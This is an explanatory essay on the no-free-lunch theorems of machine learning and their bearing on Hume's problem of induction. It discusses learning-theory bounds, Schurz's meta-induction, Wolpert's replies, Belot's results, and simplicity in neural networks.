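I.i.d. error is the right measure for predicting how many mistakes a program will make next month, as long as next month's cases come from the same source as the training data. Off-training-set (OTS) error is better for testing whether the program can do more than recall its training cases. But when test cases rarely repeat training cases, the two errors are nearly equal, so the choice between them cannot reconcile Wolpert with learning theory.

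### Small families rarely fit random labels

In that case, the explanation is that a small family of rules seldom fits the data when all targets count equally. With coin-toss labels on 100 different kinds of bowl, the chance that any of the 1.2 × 10¹⁹ "and" rules fits them all is less than one in 100 billion. With 100,000 kinds, the best rule almost always has a training error above 48 percent. The VC bound is still correct, but it is useless here because it only guarantees that the rule's i.i.d. error is also close to one half.

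A rule that fit 100 coin-toss labels would still be wrong on about half of the unseen kinds. The bound allows for these rare cases in its failure probability δ, and they are the cases Wolpert's statement is about. A learner cannot avoid this problem by "punting", Wolpert's term for answering only when a small family fits well and declining otherwise. Under the uniform average it would hardly ever answer, and its answers about unseen kinds would be no better than coin tosses.

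In an appendix, Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare two learners that use the same family of rules. One picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes, and the other the rule with the most. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, both have an average OTS error of 1/2. According to learning theory, with k rules and n examples, the first learner's expected i.i.d. error is at most √(ln k / (2n)) above the best rule's, and the second learner's is at most the same amount below the worst rule's. With a trillion equally likely kinds of input and 100,000 examples, OTS and i.i.d. error are practically equal, so the choice of measure does not remove the conflict.

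All three statements can be true only if the best and worst rules are about equally good. For the "and" rules, √(ln k / (2n)) is about 0.015. On average over all targets, the best rule's error must therefore be at least 48.5 percent and the worst rule's at most 51.5 percent. Counting directly shows that both are within a thousandth of a percentage point of 50 percent, so under the uniform average even the best rule in the family does almost no better than guessing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this as further support for the objection that the average assumes an unlearnable world.

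They also consider the conflict without the uniform average. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that there are targets on which the perverse learner, which prefers mistakes, does better than chance while the sensible learner does worse. On such a target, learning theory implies that every rule in the family has an error within about √(ln k / (2n)) of one half, so the perverse learner gains at most that much. If some rule in the family is clearly better than chance and there are enough examples, the sensible learner does better.

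This argument doesn't apply to the earlier examples where anti-cross-validation won by a wide margin, because they had very few test bowls. With two guesses and one test bowl, √(ln k / (2n)) is 0.59, which is too large to rule anything out.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald extend the guarantee to forward-validation, a simple relative of cross-validation. This method trains every candidate algorithm on the first half of the data, tests the resulting guesses on the second half, and returns the guess with the fewest mistakes. With M candidates and n examples, its expected i.i.d. error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln M / n) for any target. For 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is about 2.1 percentage points.

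This holds even if some candidates are the turncoats of Wolpert's second 1996 paper, which reverse their predictions when they receive the full training set. Forward-validation returns the guess it tested, so a turncoat cannot reverse its predictions after the test. Cross-validation usually ends by retraining the winner on all the data, which allows the reversal, so a guarantee would need an assumption that the candidates behave similarly on slightly larger training sets. Inspecting the algorithms can test that assumption, but it cannot show whether any candidate suits the target. If none does, forward-validation will return a poor guess, probably with a high held-out error.

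## Philosophers of science and the problem of induction

Learning theorists compare the rule an algorithm chooses with the other rules in a family the user supplies. Whether that family suits the world is a question about induction, which philosophers have discussed since the eighteenth century. Wolpert and Schaffer both referred to David Hume in their papers, but philosophers took a long time to respond.

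### Hume's argument

Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. If every bowl of oatmeal so far has been bad, most people expect the next to be bad too. Hume thought that such inferences rely on a principle that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot establish the principle, because a world in which tomorrow's oatmeal is different involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because it shows at most that nature has been uniform so far, and anyone who treats that as evidence about tomorrow is already relying on the principle. Hume concluded that we have no rational ground for induction.

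Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of Hume's point that logic does not make it even probable that induction will do well. This is more troubling than the accepted claim that an inductive inference can turn out wrong. The theorems support Hume's point because, for any algorithm, there are possible worlds in which it does no better than chance on unseen cases.

The theorems are also more general than Hume's argument. Hume did not define induction, and Goodman's "grue" shows how hard it is to define, since "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both extend a past pattern. The theorems need no definition because they cover every function from data to guesses, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

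The theorems alone do not rule out that experience might reveal which targets are likely. But Wolpert's example of professors Smith and Jones, in which a record of past wins cannot by itself predict the next winner, comes close to Hume's point about circularity. Someone who trusts an algorithm because it has worked must already trust a rule that extends past success to new problems. Hume's argument still gives a sceptic more in one respect, because it requires no weighting of the targets, whereas the claim that all algorithms are equally good requires weighting them equally.

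### A slow reception

Computer scientists were attacking the theorems in print and on a mailing list by 1995. Malcolm Forster was one of the first philosophers to use them. His paper *How do Simple Rules 'Fit to Reality' in a Complex World?* (1999) appeared in a journal issue about simple rules of thumb, which psychologists had found to work surprisingly well in human decisions. The theorems are relevant because a simple rule can do well only on problems that suit it. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Forster's illustration resembles their own example of guessing on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. In a note from the same year, quoted on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Forster set out to explain the idea through "a very simple example".

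In 2002 William Dembski used the name for a book, *No Free Lunch*, which argued that Darwinian evolution cannot produce certain complex structures and that an intelligence must have designed them. The search theorem does not support this conclusion, because it concerns an average over all possible functions, whereas evolution takes place only in the environments that exist.

Two chapters of a 2011 handbook of inductive logic discussed the learning theorems, one by von Luxburg and Schölkopf and one by Ronald Ortner and Hannes Leitgeb. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objected that the theorems make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience of a highly structured world. Wolpert had already answered this objection by pointing out that structure can favour either of two rival algorithms.

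Gerhard Schurz seems to have been the first philosopher to analyze the no-free-lunch theorems at length, more than twenty years after Schaffer's conservation law. In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2016) called the theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". The article appeared in *Philosophy of Science* in 2017.

### Why equal weights imply an irregular world

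Hume argued only that we have no justification for expecting induction to succeed, and left open whether it will. The theorem is more radical, because someone who gives every sequence of events the same probability must expect that no method will beat guessing.

Schurz's main objection is that equal weights rule out every sequence that a computer program could generate. Suppose each morning's oatmeal is good or bad, and all sequences are equally likely. A particular sequence of n mornings then has probability 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so any particular infinite sequence has probability 0. Every computer program is a finite text, so one can put all programs, and therefore the sequences they generate, in a numbered list. Since each sequence in this numbered list has probability 0, together they have probability 0. A person with this prior is therefore sure that the future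 follows no computable rule, whereas Hume's sceptic suspends judgement about it.

Schurz also used the theorem against the philosopher Roger White, who had proposed to justify induction a priori by arguing that it succeeds in far more sequences than it fails in. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Schurz replied that counting the sequences shows no such surplus. In the three-morning example, every method does badly in as many histories as it does well.

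### Meta-induction

Schurz's own answer to Hume starts from an idea of Hans Reichenbach, who argued in the 1930s that induction will succeed if any method does, having given up trying to prove that it is reliable. But a fortune-teller might predict well in a world where ordinary induction fails. Schurz's proposal, which Sterkenburg describes in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* as a refinement of Reichenbach's, applies induction to the methods themselves. A meta-inductivist records how well every available method has predicted so far and relies on those with the best records, which could include the fortune-teller's.

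A simple version of meta-induction follows whichever method is ahead. Suppose two forecasters predict each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty and always disagree, so exactly one is right. When they are tied, the meta-inductivist gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, which earns half a point. After ten mornings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records.

| Final score of the two forecasters | Number of records | Meta-inductivist's average score |
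|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 9–1 | 20 | 8.4 |
| 8–2 | 90 | 7.3 |
| 7–3 | 240 | 6.0 |
| 6–4 | 420 | 4.7 |
| 5–5 | 252 | 3.5 |
| All | 1,024 | 5.0 |

The meta-inductivist finishes half a point behind the better forecaster for every morning that began with the two forecasters tied. If one forecaster is always right, the meta-inductivist finishes only half a point behind. But if the lead keeps disappearing, the meta-inductivist follows the wrong forecaster every second morning and scores 2.5 out of 10, while both forecasters score 5. Schurz therefore rejects the simple rule and uses a weighted average of the methods' predictions. Each method's weight depends on how far it has outperformed the meta-inductivist.

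Averages of this kind have guaranteed error bounds for every possible sequence. In a standard version, where the weights fall exponentially with a method's past errors, the meta-inductivist's error per prediction exceeds that of the best of N methods by at most √(ln N / (2n)) after n predictions. With ten methods and 1,000 predictions, the bound is 3.4 percentage points. The result comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory. David Haussler, whom Wolpert credits with the name "no free lunch", co-wrote one of the field's founding papers, *How to Use Expert Advice* (1997).

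Schurz answers Hume in two steps. First, he proves mathematically, without appeal to experience, that meta-induction is in the long run at least as good as any method available to it. Second, ordinary inductive methods have so far predicted better than their rivals, so by meta-induction we should use them for now. Schurz argues that this is not circular, because the mathematical result already justifies relying on the methods' past record. In his lecture slides *Meta-Induction* (2020), he posed the practical question of what reason we would otherwise have to prefer science over religion.

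In the last row of the table, the meta-inductivist averages 5 out of 10, the same as a coin toss, which agrees with the no-free-lunch theorem. Schurz explains this agreement differently for the long and the short run. In the long run, if all infinite sequences are equally likely, every method's success rate converges to 1/2 with probability 1, so the sequences on which meta-induction stays clearly ahead of an inferior method have probability 0. But there are uncountably many such sequences, and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance of success.

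Meta-induction incurs some losses in the short run, as the rows for 6–4 and 5–5 show. Schurz considers them acceptable because the weighted average does very well in regular environments and avoids heavy losses in irregular ones. This is a preference about risk that someone who cares only about average performance need not share.

### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert accepts the mathematics of meta-induction but sees it as a head-to-head free lunch like those in his second 1996 paper. He holds that such advantages give a conventional Bayesian no reason to prefer one method to another, so he calls Schurz's solution to Hume's problem "subtle and rich but ultimately flawed reasoning".

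Wolpert also doubted that the guarantee is very relevant to science. Scientists do not switch theories after every new result, and they compare only a few at any time because keeping many up to date would take too much work. A method that follows the best performer so far at every step is therefore a poor model of what they do. Induction also covers far more than predicting the next item in a sequence.

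Wolpert also argued that his proof that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation under some priors refutes the idea that a meta-inductive method is guaranteed to succeed whenever any method does. Schurz replied that in this contest cross-validation has no access to its rival's predictions. The guarantee covers only methods whose predictions are available to the meta-inductivist, and if anti-cross-validation is among them, the meta-inductivist's success will approach that of anti-cross-validation. This reply is fair, but the guarantee does not ensure that any of the available methods is good, and in the records that end 5–5 neither forecaster is good.

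Wolpert and Schurz also failed to address each other's points about physics. Wolpert took Schurz to recommend the frequency-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to each possible number of tasty bowls. He objected that statistical physics successfully gives equal weight to each detailed state. For a magnet with 100 independent spins that each point up or down, the chance that all point up is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ if every detailed state is equally likely, but 1 in 101 if every possible number of upward spins is equally likely.

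Schurz answered that he had never recommended that prior, and that a prior in the philosophers' sense is a degree of belief held before any experience, not a physical probability. He is right that the success of statistical physics has little bearing on the matter, because physicists know from experiment that equal weights work for spins, whereas Hume asked what to believe without relying on such evidence.

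### Belot's results without averages

Gordon Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) avoids the dispute over weights by proving results that don't use them. Belot considers learners who see an endless sequence of zeros and ones and predict each item from those before it. In the simplest version, a learner succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Every learner has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the original fails. In this version, the twin can make the opposite prediction every time, so it is eventually always wrong on any sequence where the original is eventually always right.

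For every learner L there is also a better one. As in Putnam's argument, L fails on the sequence in which every item is the opposite of what L predicts. A new learner predicts this sequence until an item differs from it, and from then on predicts as L does. The new learner succeeds on this sequence. It also succeeds wherever L does, because every sequence on which L succeeds differs from this one at some point. The same construction yields a still better learner, and so on, so no learner is best.

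Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this goes against the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, since some learners are now strictly better than others. But on the half of all sequences where L's first prediction is right, the new learner makes one more mistake than L. On an eighth of all sequences it makes one fewer, on a sixteenth two fewer, and so on. If all sequences count equally, the gains and losses cancel exactly. Belot's criterion ignores any finite number of mistakes, so the extra one does not count against the new learner.

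Belot also shows that a learner succeeds on at most countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. This is because exactly one continuation of any finite history agrees with all of the learner's later predictions, and there are only countably many finite histories.

If the learner may keep making mistakes as long as their share shrinks to zero, it succeeds on uncountably many sequences too. Belot measures size with a game in which two players take turns adding as many items as they like to a sequence. One player wants the learner to succeed, and the other, the spoiler, wants it to fail. The spoiler can always win by adding more items than the sequence already contains, each the opposite of the learner's prediction, so that more than half of all predictions are wrong after each of the spoiler's turns. Belot proves similar results for learners that forecast probabilities and for learners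 and sequences that a computer program can generate.

These comparisons count possible sequences, so they do not show that a learner will probably fail. If the world produced only all-good and all-bad sequences, a learner that copied the previous item would succeed every time. The evil-twin argument and the claim that there is no best learner are more secure, because they do not depend on the number of sequences or their probabilities.

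### Algorithms that take a model as well as data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no learning algorithm that works from data alone is universal, but they deny that this threatens the algorithms people use. Their argument draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who in 1988 accused Hume of a logical slip. Every inductive inference relies on some assumption, but it does not follow that they all rely on the same one, such as the uniformity of nature, just as every child has a mother but no one woman is the mother of every child. Samir Okasha argued similarly that there are no universal rules for getting from data to beliefs. He accepted Bayes's rule because its result also depends on the person's earlier beliefs.

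Wolpert defines a learning algorithm as a function from training sets to guesses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call such algorithms "data-only" and argue that many standard algorithms are instead "model-dependent", meaning that they also take as input a model that expresses the user's assumptions. For example, the algorithm that returns the rule with the fewest training mistakes must be given a set of rules to choose from.

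Suppose again that an eater has tried six kinds of oatmeal, all bad, and only the two hot, bright kinds remain. If the family contains the rules that depend on at most one attribute, the algorithm returns "never tasty". If the family contains only "tasty if hot and bright" and its opposite, the algorithm returns "tasty if hot and bright". The same data thus lead to opposite predictions about the two remaining kinds, so it makes little sense to ask which kind of world the algorithm suits until the family is specified. One can still ask whether the algorithm makes good use of whatever family it receives.

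Learning theory answers that question in a way that distinguishes cross-validation from the reverse method. With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, as in the earlier example, forward-validation has an expected error within 2.1 percentage points of the best candidate's on any target. By the same mathematics, the reverse method has an expected error within 2.1 points of the worst candidate's. If the best candidate errs 5 percent of the time and the worst 45 percent, forward-validation has an expected error of at most 7.1 percent and the reverse method at least 42.9 percent.

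Wolpert treated the list of candidates as part of the algorithm. This is legitimate, and the theorem then applies, but it hides that a scientist who uses cross-validation and one who uses its reverse can start from the same assumptions, and only the first makes good use of them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and say they cannot imagine an interesting guarantee in favour of anti-cross-validation. Such a guarantee does exist for small problems, in the earlier case where all candidates are equally accurate overall. But if there are a million equally likely inputs and 10,000 of them are in the training set, 100 extra training mistakes lower the off-training-set (OTS) error by only 0.01 percentage points.

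### What a sceptic can still ask

The guarantee does not show that any candidate rule is good. A mango buyer who considers only rules about colour and softness relies on experience with earlier mangoes, and the inference from that experience relied on assumptions drawn from still earlier experience. Hume's circular justification becomes an endless regress. Okasha finds the regress less troubling, because nobody has to defend a single untestable assumption about the whole world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter, but they observe that the regress soon leads outside machine learning, to assumptions that no algorithm produced. In their view, the theorems therefore do not deepen Hume's problem, and justifying what a program learns leads back to that same problem.

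A sceptic can also question the assumption that training cases and future cases come independently from the same distribution, which Sterkenburg notes is already a kind of uniformity principle. If the mango seller changes suppliers, the bound no longer applies, and a rule with an excellent record may fail.

Not all learning methods divide neatly into an algorithm and a model. In deep learning, the user chooses a network that can represent a very wide range of rules, and much of the bias comes from the training procedure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledged in 2021 that their account fits this case less well, and two papers from 2026 discuss it in terms of Occam's razor.

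### Occam's razor in 2026

In the version of his paper dated June 2026, Sterkenburg asks whether learning theory can justify a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. He argues for simplicity as a means to an end. Learners who want assurance that training error is a good guide to error on new cases need a family of rules with a finite VC dimension, and a smaller dimension gives a stronger assurance. They therefore have a reason to keep the family simple, whatever the world is like. Taken to the extreme, this advice leaves a family with a single rule and nothing to learn. Learners also need a family that is likely to contain a good rule, and mathematics alone cannot tell them which family that is.

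Vladimir Vapnik's method of structural risk minimization partly automates the compromise. The user orders several families of rules and gives each a share of the permitted failure probability. The method then chooses the rule that minimizes training error plus a penalty, which is larger for more flexible families and for families with smaller shares.

Suppose that bowls have 40 yes/no attributes and the rules join conditions with "and". There are 81 rules with at most one condition and 82,241 with at most three. If the permitted failure probability is 5 percent, with half of it assigned to the first family and an eighth to the second, the penalties with 1,000 examples are 6.6 and 9.2 percentage points. The method therefore selects a one-condition rule with 10 percent training error over a three-condition rule with 8 percent. With 100,000 examples the penalties fall to 0.7 and 0.9 points,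 and the method selects the three-condition rule.

This calculation does not assume that short rules are more often true. The user decides which families to include, how to order them, and how large a share each receives. A user who put a small family of very intricate rules first would make the method favour intricate rules. The argument justifies trading fit against the size of the family, but the user's choice of which rules go in the small families is still an inductive bias of the kind that the no-free-lunch theorems require.

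Sterkenburg and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated August 2026, examine neural networks, whose families of rules are too large for these guarantees. In experiments from 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. Popular networks still fit the training labels almost perfectly, which a small family of rules could not have done. Yet when trained on the real labels, the same networks also classified new images well, even without the usual techniques for penalizing complexity.

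Label noise makes the difficulty more precise. If 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, a network that fits every training label has zero training error but at least 10 percent error on new cases. The gap remains at least that large however much data there is, so no guarantee of a small gap can apply.

A popular explanation is that the training procedure prefers the simplest of the many rules that fit perfectly. For example, in linear models with at least as many attributes as examples, the standard procedure provably ends at the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" now describes a single rule, whereas the theorems of learning theory concern whole families. Rules that look simple can form a family that is complex in the sense learning theory uses. The curves sin(ax) have only one adjustable number, a, but for suitable points they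 can produce every possible pattern of labels, so their VC dimension is infinite.

They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single rule to its accuracy on new cases. They conclude that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about which targets occur look like a familiar principle of method. The assumption may well be true of photographs and text, and the success of the networks is some evidence that it is, but its content depends on how the inputs are described. If one attribute is a weight, recording it in grams instead of kilograms can change which perfect fit has the smallest coefficients, and therefore the predictions for every new case.
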